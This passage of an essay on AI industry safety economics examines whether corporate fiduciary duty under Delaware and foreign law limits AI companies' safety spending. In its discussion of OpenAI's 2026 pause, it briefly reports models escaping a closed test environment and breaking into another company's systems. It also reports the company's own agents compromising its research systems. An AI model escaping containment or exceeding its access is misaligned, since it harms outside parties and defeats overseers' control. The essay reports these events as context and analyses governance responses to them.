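The length of testing before a release may also be becoming a worse measure of safety effort. OpenAI described one reason in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, found kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and paused their access while it built new tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm before release, during training or internal tests. A company that moved its tests earlier in response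 might have a shorter testing period just before release but a safer model.

### When safety cost something

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Its policy required these protections, and the company credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. They mostly protect outsiders, which is hard to reconcile with the fiduciary argument. However, Anthropic says they came at "reasonable costs", and it kept them when it rewrote the policy in 2026. Protection against theft by hostile states, which would cost far more, became its recommendation for the whole industry.

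Anthropic kept the safety commitments it could afford and made the expensive ones depend on what others did. Directors who weighed each measure against lost profit might have made the same choice, but so might a well-meaning company that feared losing its place to a less careful competitor.

In a second case, Anthropic was leading the race when it announced Mythos in April 2026. It was working with leading cybersecurity companies to repair thousands of previously unknown software flaws that the model had found, as thezvi describes. This work helped many people who would never pay for the model. It also served Anthropic's interest in selling powerful models without being blamed for a wave of hacking. The cost of this work is unknown.

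OpenAI made a larger and better documented sacrifice that summer. In July, some of its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might have critical hacking abilities. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

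Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down without a visible lead, while its closest competitor carried on. A follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model would have kept racing, but Astra may have put OpenAI ahead internally, which would make it a leader slowing down. Either way, this is the clearest case of a company near the front cutting capability work for safety.

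OpenAI published figures for part of its training in *Research acceleration* (2026). In the week after it imposed special restrictions on Astra, it reduced the chips assigned to Astra-class models by 59.2% and increased those assigned to other models by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. These percentages imply that, for every 100 chips initially in the analysed workloads, Astra-class models went from 25.5 to 10.4 and other models from 74.5 to 87.3. Total use fell by only about 2%.

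Those figures leave out the earlier two-week pause, when training compute fell sharply. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute in Astra-class training experiments went to tests of new safety and security measures. But once researchers could use the chips on other models, they did. A company can therefore obey a strict limit on its most dangerous model while its capability research as a whole barely slows.

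The pause also left OpenAI with a continuing expense. It now monitors its strongest models much more closely during training and testing, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run them in that work. This figure is unrelated to the 20% from 2023. If the monitored work took up 30% of the company's compute, monitoring would take another 6%, but at 5% it would take only 1%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI has not said which is closer, though it did say that it won't pass the cost on to customers. This spending may also last longer than a research budget, because OpenAI has made monitoring a condition of running the work, whereas the Superalignment team had to request its chips every quarter.

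A board that cared only about shareholders could have approved all of this, because the company's own AI agents had compromised its research systems and a repeat could have been very expensive. The pause is therefore good evidence that danger to the company can interrupt a race, but much weaker evidence that the company would spend as much to prevent harm that fell only on outsiders.

### Employees who want safety

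A company's researchers are another source of pressure. Leike told The New Yorker that the Superalignment announcement was "a pretty effective retention tool". In 2024, at least six safety researchers besides Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI within a few months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. By August 2026, the company had also lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause.

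If good researchers prefer to work for careful companies, safety brings in some profit even when customers don't care about it, which raises *v* in the fiduciary argument. A close race could strengthen this effect, because researchers who are unhappy at one leading company can more easily find equally interesting work at another. This would partly offset the pressure to cut corners.

But researchers respond to what they can see. The promise of chips in July 2023 helped to keep them, and they learned only gradually that the chips weren't coming. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of a commitment by announcing it, while avoiding most of the cost, at least until people start to leave.

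These accounts have biases in both directions. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened to take departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said the company had never enforced this term and would change it. Such terms discourage criticism, so the public record may be too kind to the company. But satisfied employees have little reason to talk to reporters about a compute budget, so the record may also be too harsh.

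Those who stay continue to disagree. Since Kokotajlo left OpenAI, its employees have invited him to speak about his safety research. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that people at AI companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". He opposes further scaling, so he may notice doubters more than others would, but his account suggests that many people doing capability work aren't indifferent to the danger.

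### Proposals to slow down together

By August 2026, the leading companies had signed a joint letter in favour of "pacing the frontier", and in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained that pacing means companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Freedman thought that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

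In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that this wouldn't be enough. He wants governments or other outside bodies to turn policies such as the Preparedness Framework into safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

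Pachocki also says that OpenAI continues to direct its research toward AI that improves itself because he considers this the only way to stay at the frontier. Years earlier, the company sought far more computing power because it believed that only a company at the frontier could influence the effects of advanced AI. Anthropic similarly argues that if it paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace.

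This reasoning can lead companies to behave as the claim describes even without any duty to shareholders, because a trailing company must catch up to have influence and a leading one must stay ahead to keep it. The belief is also convenient for people whose shares gain value when the company grows, and outsiders can't tell how sincerely they hold it. It justifies slowing down only when others do too, or when the danger is so close that influence would be worth little.

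Investors' expectations have a similar effect. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and face pressure to keep producing better models to justify those valuations. Of the pressures described in these episodes, this one comes closest to the shareholder explanation, but it comes from the market for shares rather than from the law.

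The calls for an agreement fit the view that competition keeps companies from doing more safety work, since companies content with the race wouldn't need one. But boards that care only about profit could also want an agreement, because Gan's labs would also profit from a slow common pace. A company that competition had held back would use some of the extra time to protect people who will never buy its products, while one that served only its shareholders would do only the safety work that pays for itself.

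## What company law requires of directors

The fiduciary argument concerns how much a board may legally spend on safety. Its first premise is that directors must run the company for the benefit of its shareholders, and its fourth is that they therefore may not fund safety beyond the point where it pays for itself.

In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors, wherever the company has its offices. For most of the large AI companies, that state has been Delaware. Meta was a Delaware corporation when a court there ruled on its directors' duties in April 2024. Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic have also been Delaware companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

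Delaware judges distinguish between the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, and the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when someone sues them. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the ruling about Meta, Laster (2024) explains that judges now make this distinction openly because the duties they describe are stricter than the tests they apply. A director can therefore fall short of the standard of conduct and still win in court. The premise about shareholders' benefit concerns the standard of conduct, and the premise about what directors may spend depends mostly on the standard of review.

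### Profit as the aim

The best-known statement of shareholder primacy comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and expected to earn more than $60 million in the coming year. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, stopped paying special dividends. He planned to build a smelter, roughly double the factory and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, giving up at least $48 million a year. Minority shareholders sued. Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public.

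The court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that profit but may not adopt a different purpose. It upheld an order to pay a large dividend.

The court also let Ford go ahead with the expansion. The judges wrote that they were "not business experts" and that companies must often plan far ahead. They left wages and prices to the directors, and calculated that the company could spend about $24 million on everything it planned and still have nearly $30 million left. They ruled against Ford only over cash that the company had no immediate use for. An AI company that spends money on safety research is in a better position than Ford was with that cash, because it is putting the money into its own operations.

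Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about profit a gratuitous remark. Roe (2021) traces Ford's decisions to business circumstances, including a very profitable monopoly and the need for cash to build the River Rouge factory. If Roe is right, Ford had commercial reasons for much of what he did and hurt his case by talking like a philanthropist.

Delaware's closest equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a classified-advertising website that let most people advertise for free. eBay had bought a minority stake for millions of dollars and then started a competing service. In response, the two men adopted a rights plan, which makes acquiring a large block of shares prohibitively expensive. The plan prevented eBay from selling its whole stake to a single buyer. Newmark and Buckmaster defended it as a way to protect craigslist's public-service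 culture after their deaths.

The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's disputes about companies, cancelled the plan. The judge admired the founders' wish to serve communities but held that, because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

An AI company's board could not ignore this ruling, but two features of the case limit its reach. First, courts make directors justify rights plans because these plans can protect managers from takeovers, whereas a shareholder who challenges an ordinary spending decision has to make the case against it. Second, the judge wrote that, in ordinary decisions, the court would not question rational judgments about how higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture might eventually benefit shareholders, and the company kept its free advertisements after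 the ruling.

He added that nobody could have objected if the two founders had been the only shareholders affected. A company whose investors all accept a costly safety policy is therefore unlikely to be sued over it, at least until one of them sells shares to somebody who disagrees.

Shareholder primacy is strictest when a company is for sale. In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon had two bidders. Its board favoured the one that promised to support the price of Revlon's recently issued notes, partly to help the noteholders. As Laster recounts, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once the directors had decided to sell, they had become auctioneers whose task was to get the best price for the shareholders. The court held that helping the noteholders at the shareholders' expense was disloyal.

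Suppose the board of an ordinary AI company has decided to sell it for cash. One bidder offers $100 billion and intends to close the safety team. Another offers $95 billion and promises to keep it. Under the Revlon ruling, the board could not take the lower offer for the sake of the public. Before it decided to sell, the board could have refused both offers and kept the team, as long as it could point to some rational benefit to shareholders. The strict rule therefore applies to the sale of the company, which is rare, and not to the yearly budget.

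### Harm to the rest of the economy

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, brought the most direct challenge to the idea that directors may ignore harm outside their company. He based his argument on shareholders' interests rather than the public's, but said that caring about shareholders would lead to much the same result.

Most of Meta's public shareholders are large institutions, such as index funds, that own pieces of thousands of companies. If Meta earns an extra dollar by doing two dollars' worth of damage to the rest of the economy, these investors lose more than they gain. McRitchie claimed that Meta had profited at the economy's expense by keeping people engaged on its platforms, to the detriment of users' mental health and public debate. In his complaint, he compared the $5 billion the board had cited as safety spending with the $44 billion Meta spent on buying back its shares in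 2021.

Laster had to assume at this stage that all the factual claims were true, and he still dismissed the case. Delaware directors serve shareholders as owners of one company. They have no duty to consider those shareholders' other investments or the economy as a whole.

Suppose releasing an AI model early would earn its developer $10 billion and cost other companies $30 billion, for instance because criminals use it to attack their computer systems. An index fund that owns 5% of the developer and 5% of the other companies would gain $0.5 billion and lose $1.5 billion. The fund would want the developer to wait, but the developer's directors may release the model anyway, and the fund can't sue them for its net loss of $1 billion.

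The same conflict appears in Gan's calculation for three racing AI labs, where an investor with equal stakes in all three would prefer the slow path. Under the Meta ruling, Delaware directors have no duty to take that path for that investor. Even McRitchie's theory would have covered only harm that reduces the value of investments, so a disaster whose victims own no shares and work for no listed company would barely have counted.

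Laster's ruling settles what shareholders can force a board to do, but it is less clear what a board may choose to do. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), the law professor Jeffrey Gordon agrees that no court can order directors to reduce outside harm. But he thinks Laster's language goes too far, because boards already adapt to investors with many holdings. They pay out spare cash and take bigger risks than an investor with everything in one company would like, and nobody treats this as a breach of duty. Gordon concludes that directors may also decide to avoid harming outsiders, and that shareholders who disagree can vote them out.

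Gordon's reading would give a safety-minded board a lot of discretion, but it is hard to reconcile with the craigslist ruling and with Laster's own statement that directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value. Most boards will never need to know which reading is correct, because they can usually name some benefit to the company.

Directors also have a duty to obey the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. According to Laster, a Delaware director who knowingly breaks the law for profit is disloyal to the company. Suppose a statute requires a safety test, the fine for skipping it is $1 million, and skipping it would earn the company $500 million. Laster flatly rejects the argument, made by some economists, that the company should skip the test and treat the fine as a price. A legislature can therefore require safety work without changing company law, and the board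 can't refuse by citing shareholders' interests.

Laster considers this the right way to deal with externalities. If Delaware tried to address them through directors' duties, companies that disliked the rule could incorporate in another state. He also describes how a company can rewrite its directors' duties in its charter, as public benefit corporations do.

### The business judgment rule

When a shareholder challenges an ordinary business decision, a Delaware court presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. It will not replace their decision with its own if the decision has any rational business purpose. As the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in the craigslist case, a shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in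 it, were not fully informed, or did not act in good faith. The directors must then prove that what they did was entirely fair to the company.

*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois case about a Delaware corporation, shows how far this deference can go. By 1966, every major-league baseball team except the Chicago Cubs played night games, which sold more tickets because people could come after work. The Cubs were losing money on baseball, but Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the shares, refused to install lights. The complaint alleged that he believed baseball was a daytime sport and night games would harm the neighbourhood, and that he had admitted he didn't care whether the club would gain financially.

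The shareholder who sued Wrigley lost without a trial. The judges suggested business reasons that Wrigley had not given: fans might avoid a stadium in a run-down area, and the club had an interest in the value of its property. They did not decide whether these reasons were good. They also ruled that directors don't have to copy other companies, even when their own company is losing money.

By that reasoning, a board that insists on eight weeks of testing does not break its duty by falling behind, even if every other AI company releases its models after one week. However, the Cubs case is old and was decided outside Delaware, and the shareholder had not claimed that night games would bring in more than they cost. A Delaware judge today might be less willing to supply business reasons for a director who openly dismissed his company's finances.

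### A lawsuit over a two-month delay

Suppose the board of an ordinary Delaware company postpones a new AI model by two months and moves 10% of its R&D compute from capability to safety. The delay costs $4 billion in profit, the lost capability research costs another $1 billion, and a shareholder sues.

In the first version of the case, the board has a business reason on record. According to the minutes, the directors expect the measures to reduce the chance of an accident that would cost the company $200 billion from 5% to 2%. That is worth $6 billion to the company, a billion more than the measures cost. The suit would go roughly as follows:

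1. *The shareholder needs the right to sue.* The lost profit belonged to the company, so the shareholder has to sue on the company's behalf, and the company would receive any damages. A shareholder normally has to ask the board to bring the claim first. The exception is when asking would be futile because too many of the directors are likely to be liable themselves. Here they aren't, so the case may well end at this step.
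2. *The shareholder looks for a conflict of interest.* Directors who own shares lose money from the delay along with everyone else. The answer would be different if most of them also had large stakes in a rival that gained from it.
3. *The shareholder attacks the board's preparation.* The minutes show that the directors read the test results, questioned the engineers and asked what the delay would cost. If they had decided in ten minutes without any documents, this attack would have a better chance.
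4. *The shareholder attacks the reasoning.* An expert testifies that the measures would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth $2 billion, so the board has wasted $3 billion. The judge does not have to choose between the estimates. A sensible person could believe that fewer accidents are good for the company, and that is enough.

The shareholder loses, almost certainly before trial. Many Delaware companies also have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for honest mistakes, even careless ones.

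Directors can therefore take safety measures well beyond the point that maximises profit, whether out of caution or by mistake. A court asks whether they could rationally have believed that a measure would help the company, and does not check whether it brings in more profit than the delay costs.

In the second version of the case, the directors make the same decision but record a purely altruistic reason in the minutes. They write that the measures will cost the company $5 billion and will not benefit it, even in the long run, and that they are adopting them for the sake of people outside the company.

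The directors still have no conflict of interest and are still well informed, but this time the shareholder challenges their good faith. Laster writes that if Meta's directors had deliberately pursued the wrong objective, they could conceivably have acted in bad faith, and the clause protecting them from damages would then not apply. He was describing what would follow if McRitchie's theory were correct, but the reasoning fits directors who knowingly give up on their shareholders' interests. A claim of bad faith would also help the shareholder at the start of the case, because directors who face a real risk of liability can't be trusted to decide whether the company should sue them.

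The suit would therefore have a good chance of reaching trial. The directors' lawyers could cite the Cubs case and ask the judge to suppose a business reason, such as a better reputation, but that argument would be hard to make when the directors have written that no such benefit exists. The directors would have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company, and their own minutes would be evidence against them.

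Winning the case might not help the shareholder much. The two-month delay would be over long before the judgment (the craigslist founders acted in 2008 and the court ruled in 2010). A judge could order the board to reconsider its allocation of computing power. Damages are also possible, but the shareholder would have to prove how much profit an unreleased model would have made. The Ford court ordered a dividend and the craigslist court cancelled a rights plan, and both remedies are much simpler than calculating the value of two months in an AI race.

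The usual case falls between these versions: directors care about the public and also see some benefit to the company. They can openly say that profit is not their only motive. The Revlon ruling allows a board to consider other people's interests if shareholders receive "rationally related benefits", and an honest board can find such benefits in most safety work. Customers prefer reliable products, researchers prefer careful employers, and a disaster that kills many people would probably ruin the company that caused it.

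The more a company gives up for safety, the harder it is for directors to argue that shareholders benefit. They can easily justify a two-month delay as risk management. It would be much harder to describe stopping all capability research for ten years, while rivals took every customer, as good for the company, though a board that sincerely expected the research to destroy the company could try.

These rules apply whether or not the company is ahead. A leader will find it easier to write a business case for the delay because it loses less by waiting, but a court would defer to a trailing company's board in the same way. The business judgment rule also protects a board that decides against more safety, so it is compatible with almost any relationship between safety spending and position in the race.

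### The duty to watch for disasters

Directors can also lose a lawsuit for paying too little attention to safety. Since *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a health-care company that had broken the law, directors have had a duty to oversee the company's operations. Shareholders can sue a board that made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or that had one and deliberately ignored its warnings.

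For years, shareholders who brought such claims nearly always lost. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products led to widespread recalls in 2015. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2019), investigators linked the contamination to three deaths. The shareholders alleged that managers reported to the board on operations in general but were not required to mention food safety and decided for themselves whether to do so.

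The court let the suit continue. A board need not prevent every accident, but it must make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try", to put a reasonable monitoring system in place (ruling quoted in Jones Day, 2019). This duty is strongest for legal compliance on matters critical to the business, such as food safety at a company that makes only ice cream.

Two years later, Zurn (2021) applied the same principle to aircraft safety in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's shareholders claimed that the board had no proper system for overseeing safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. The judge allowed the claims against the directors to proceed but dismissed those against the officers. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the case, the shareholders did not have to ask the board to sue first, because most of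 the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. JD Supra reports that the case settled for $237.5 million and that the allegations included a misplaced focus on rapid production.

An AI company could be in a similar position. Suppose its directors never see the results of tests for dangerous abilities, criminals then use its model to help them attack hospitals, and the company pays $10 billion in fines and compensation. Shareholders could argue that safety is as critical to an AI developer as to an aircraft manufacturer. Their case would be stronger if the board had ignored an earlier warning, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

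But the duty is to pay attention, not to spend any particular amount. If the directors had received a safety report every month, discussed it and decided to release the model anyway, they would probably have done what *Caremark* requires, provided the release was legal. Setting up a committee and a reporting system costs a tiny fraction of what it would cost to move 10% of R&D compute. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) advises boards to document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders who demand records, which a company can do without hiring any more safety researchers.

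The claim remains very hard to win. Zurn called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" even as she let the Boeing suit proceed (quoted in Mondaq, 2021). In August 2026, she dismissed a later suit that two Ohio pension funds had helped to bring (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026). The lawyers Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley report that the dismissal was complete and final, and that the ruling emphasised the deference courts owe to directors. Shareholders therefore have limited reason to expect the first Boeing case to force AI companies to take more care.

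The oversight duty also does little about harm that falls only on people outside the company, which is the harm that matters most to the fiduciary argument. It makes directors watch for disasters that would hurt the company itself. Boeing's shareholders, for example, sued over the company's losses from the crashes, not over the deaths. If an AI system caused $100 billion of damage that nobody could trace to its developer, the company would lose nothing and its shareholders would have no damages to claim.

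Some scholars want courts to require more of directors. In *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Michael Siebecker proposes that directors of large companies be required to use modern risk-detection tools unless they have a sound reason not to. An AI developer would struggle to plead ignorance under such a rule, since it builds some of the best tools itself. But the rule is only a proposal, and it would still let the board decide how much to spend on safety.

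### Do directors have to put shareholders first?

Lawyers who agree on what happened in these cases still disagree on whether shareholder primacy is binding law. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015) that it is. In his view, directors may treat employees and the public well only as a means of benefiting shareholders in the long run. He cited both the rulings and the structure of the law, which lets only shareholders elect directors and sue them. But he has also called for reforms to protect workers and others, and he thinks that denying what the law requires makes reform less likely.

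Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, took the opposite view in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008). She considered the sentence about profit an aside in an old Michigan case about a majority shareholder mistreating a minority. Courts almost never punish directors for failing to maximise profit, and the business judgment rule makes it nearly impossible for courts to do so. On this view, directors have little real duty to maximise profit, because no one can enforce it.

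The craigslist ruling came two years later, and *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) notes that many commentators saw it as decisive proof that a for-profit company has only one lawful objective. Stout's supporters can answer that it also involved two controlling shareholders putting pressure on a minority shareholder. They can also cite *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court observed that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. But that case was about religious freedom under a federal statute, so the remark doesn't bind Delaware judges deciding what directors owe their shareholders.

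Strine's view of what Delaware directors are supposed to aim for seems stronger than Stout's. Laster's 2024 opinion describes an obligation to maximise long-term value for shareholders, and the craigslist judge refused to accept a policy that openly rejected that aim. Stout was right that courts do little to enforce the obligation. In the worked example, the board with a business reason wins on either view. The dispute matters only for a board that admits it expects to lose money for its shareholders, and few boards would put that in writing.

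The first premise is therefore roughly true of ordinary Delaware companies, but the fourth does not follow from it. Hinton has said that Google is legally obliged to maximise utility for its shareholders. This describes the law's aim fairly well, but not what a court would do if the board of Google's parent spent more on safety.

### Outside the United States

Company statutes do not support the broad claim, often implicit in the fiduciary argument, that directors in most countries must put shareholders first. The table gives the main provision in ten countries and shows who, apart from the company itself, can take directors to court over it.

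| Country | Provision | What directors must pursue | Who else can sue on the company's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Corporations Act 2001, section 181 | The company's best interests | Shareholders and officers, with a court's permission |
| Ireland | Companies Act 2014, sections 224 and 228 | The company's interests as the director sees them, with regard to employees as well as shareholders | Shareholders, in a few exceptional situations |
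| South Africa | Companies Act 2008, section 76 | The company's best interests | Shareholders, directors, trade unions and others, all with a court's permission |
| United Kingdom | Companies Act 2006, section 172 | The company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, with regard to employees, the community and the environment | Shareholders, with a court's permission |
| Canada | Canada Business Corporations Act, section 122 | The company's best interests; directors may consider employees, consumers, the environment and others | Shareholders, directors and anyone else the court considers a proper person, with its permission |
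| Germany | Stock Corporation Act, sections 76 and 93 | The good of the company, which the management board runs on its own responsibility | Shareholders with 1% of the capital or a nominal €100,000, with a court's permission |
| France | Civil Code, article 1833 | The company's interest, taking social and environmental issues into account | Any shareholder |
| India | Companies Act 2013, section 166 | The interests of shareholders, the company, employees and the community, and the protection of the environment | Groups of shareholders or depositors above a minimum size |
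| Japan | Companies Act, article 355 | Loyal service to the company | Shareholders, usually after holding shares for six months |
| China | Company Law, articles 20 and 180 | The company's best interests; the company must also consider employees, consumers and the environment | In joint-stock companies, holders of 1% of the shares for 180 days |

Only the British provision makes shareholders' benefit the sole goal of directors, and even it requires them to consider other people. India's lists shareholders with employees and the community, without ranking them. Most of the others refer to the company, which leaves open whose interests count as the company's.

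Courts and custom have filled that gap in different ways. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* classifies Australia, Ireland and South Africa as shareholder-primacy countries because lawyers there have traditionally equated the company's interests with those of its shareholders. But their statutes do not forbid boards from considering other people's interests, and Ireland's requires boards to consider those of employees, though in a separate section from the main duty. In Canada, the Supreme Court ruled in *BCE* (2008) that no group's interests automatically come first and that directors should treat those affected fairly. In large German companies, employees elect up to half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and can dismiss them for good cause.

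Directors owe the duties in the table mainly to the company, so outsiders often can't enforce them. A member of the public who fears a dangerous AI model usually can't sue a British, French or Indian director for neglecting the community. South African courts can let trade unions bring a claim on the company's behalf, and Canadian courts can let other people do so, but both routes suit employees better than the potential victims of an accident. Japan and China let outsiders claim damages from directors who harm them deliberately or through gross negligence, but only after the harm has happened, and a catastrophe may leave nobody able to pay.

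Courts elsewhere are about as reluctant as Delaware's to overrule a board. ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned a few shares in Shell, tried to sue the oil company's directors in England in 2023 over their climate strategy. The High Court refused permission because balancing the considerations in section 172 was a commercial decision for the directors. German law also has a business judgment rule, which protects managers who reasonably believed, based on adequate information, that they were acting for the company's good. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes the duty to act in the company's best interests as rarely enforced.

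The courts' reluctance to overrule directors protects a British board from shareholders who object, whether it spends two extra months testing a model or releases it early. Changing the wording of a statute may therefore make little difference. New Zealand amended its law to confirm that directors may consider matters other than profit, but the government soon proposed repealing the amendment because boards already had that freedom.

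Directors' duties also depend on which company in a group they serve. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Alphabet owns it. Section 172 therefore requires its British directors to act for the benefit of their shareholder, an American parent company with a Delaware board. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so the Chinese provisions in the table do not directly govern its board.

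The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 show no sign that developers in countries where directors are expected to consider society do better on safety than those under Delaware law, as they should if the wording of company law had a strong effect. On preparation for AI systems that people might lose control of, the French company Mistral and three Chinese developers all failed, while the three companies that passed are Delaware companies or belong to one. This is a weak test, because those that failed are smaller and further behind, and some disclosed very little. Two of those that passed are also public benefit corporations, whose charters change what their directors owe to shareholders.

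## What AI companies' charters allow

An ordinary Delaware board can spend heavily on safety work as long as it can name some benefit to the company. Several AI developers wanted more freedom and chose other legal forms, which allows a rough test of the fiduciary argument. If the duty to shareholders limits safety spending, companies that have loosened the duty should spend differently from Alphabet and Meta, which haven't.

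| Company | Legal form | Whose interests directors serve | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, people the company affects, and its public purpose | An independent trust (four of seven seats) and the founders (three) |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The same three, but only the mission on safety and security | The nonprofit |
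| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Elon Musk, who has most of the votes |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes |

### The duty to balance

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't rank the three. Directors satisfy their duties when making a balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

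A company whose charter names the responsible development of AI as its purpose is legally permitted, but not required, to spend altruistically. Suppose its board delayed a model by two months at a cost of $5 billion and wrote in its minutes that the company would gain nothing from the delay. Those minutes would be a good defence, though at an ordinary company they could send the case to trial. But the board would probably also win if it released the model with its tests unfinished and wrote that patients needed the model's medical abilities and shareholders needed the revenue.

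Enforcement is weak. A company's public benefit purpose doesn't give its directors a duty to members of the public, so someone who fears an AI model can't sue its developer's board for neglecting that purpose. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion. Anthropic's stock market listing therefore made such a suit far cheaper to bring, since about 24,100 shares at the offering price are now enough. A safety charity could afford that, but it would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the board's decision. Damages are also unlikely, because under the statute a failure to balance competing interests isn't bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The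 company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the statute doesn't require an outside audit.

Public benefit corporation status probably matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price. An AI company with this status could, for example, accept $95 billion from a buyer who promised to keep its safety team over $100 billion from one who didn't.

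There is little experience to draw on. The few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic, and none makes a product that its own managers think might kill everyone.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, valued at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It remains a public benefit corporation. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their interests with those of others, and it calls its governance "novel".

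The founders' letter in the prospectus goes a little further. According to the summary in *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic keeps the option of moving more slowly to make its systems safer, even if this weakens its competitive position. The founders give the example of a model that they at first held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. They also promise to keep advertising out of Claude, since advertising revenue would create pressure to keep people using it for longer.

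A charter that allows a company to slow down doesn't commit it to doing so. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as ruling out most of "pacing the frontier" unless the whole industry takes part, except for placing outside evaluators inside the company. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research, and thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. That may partly reflect the audience, since lawyers write a prospectus to warn people who might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to anybody else.

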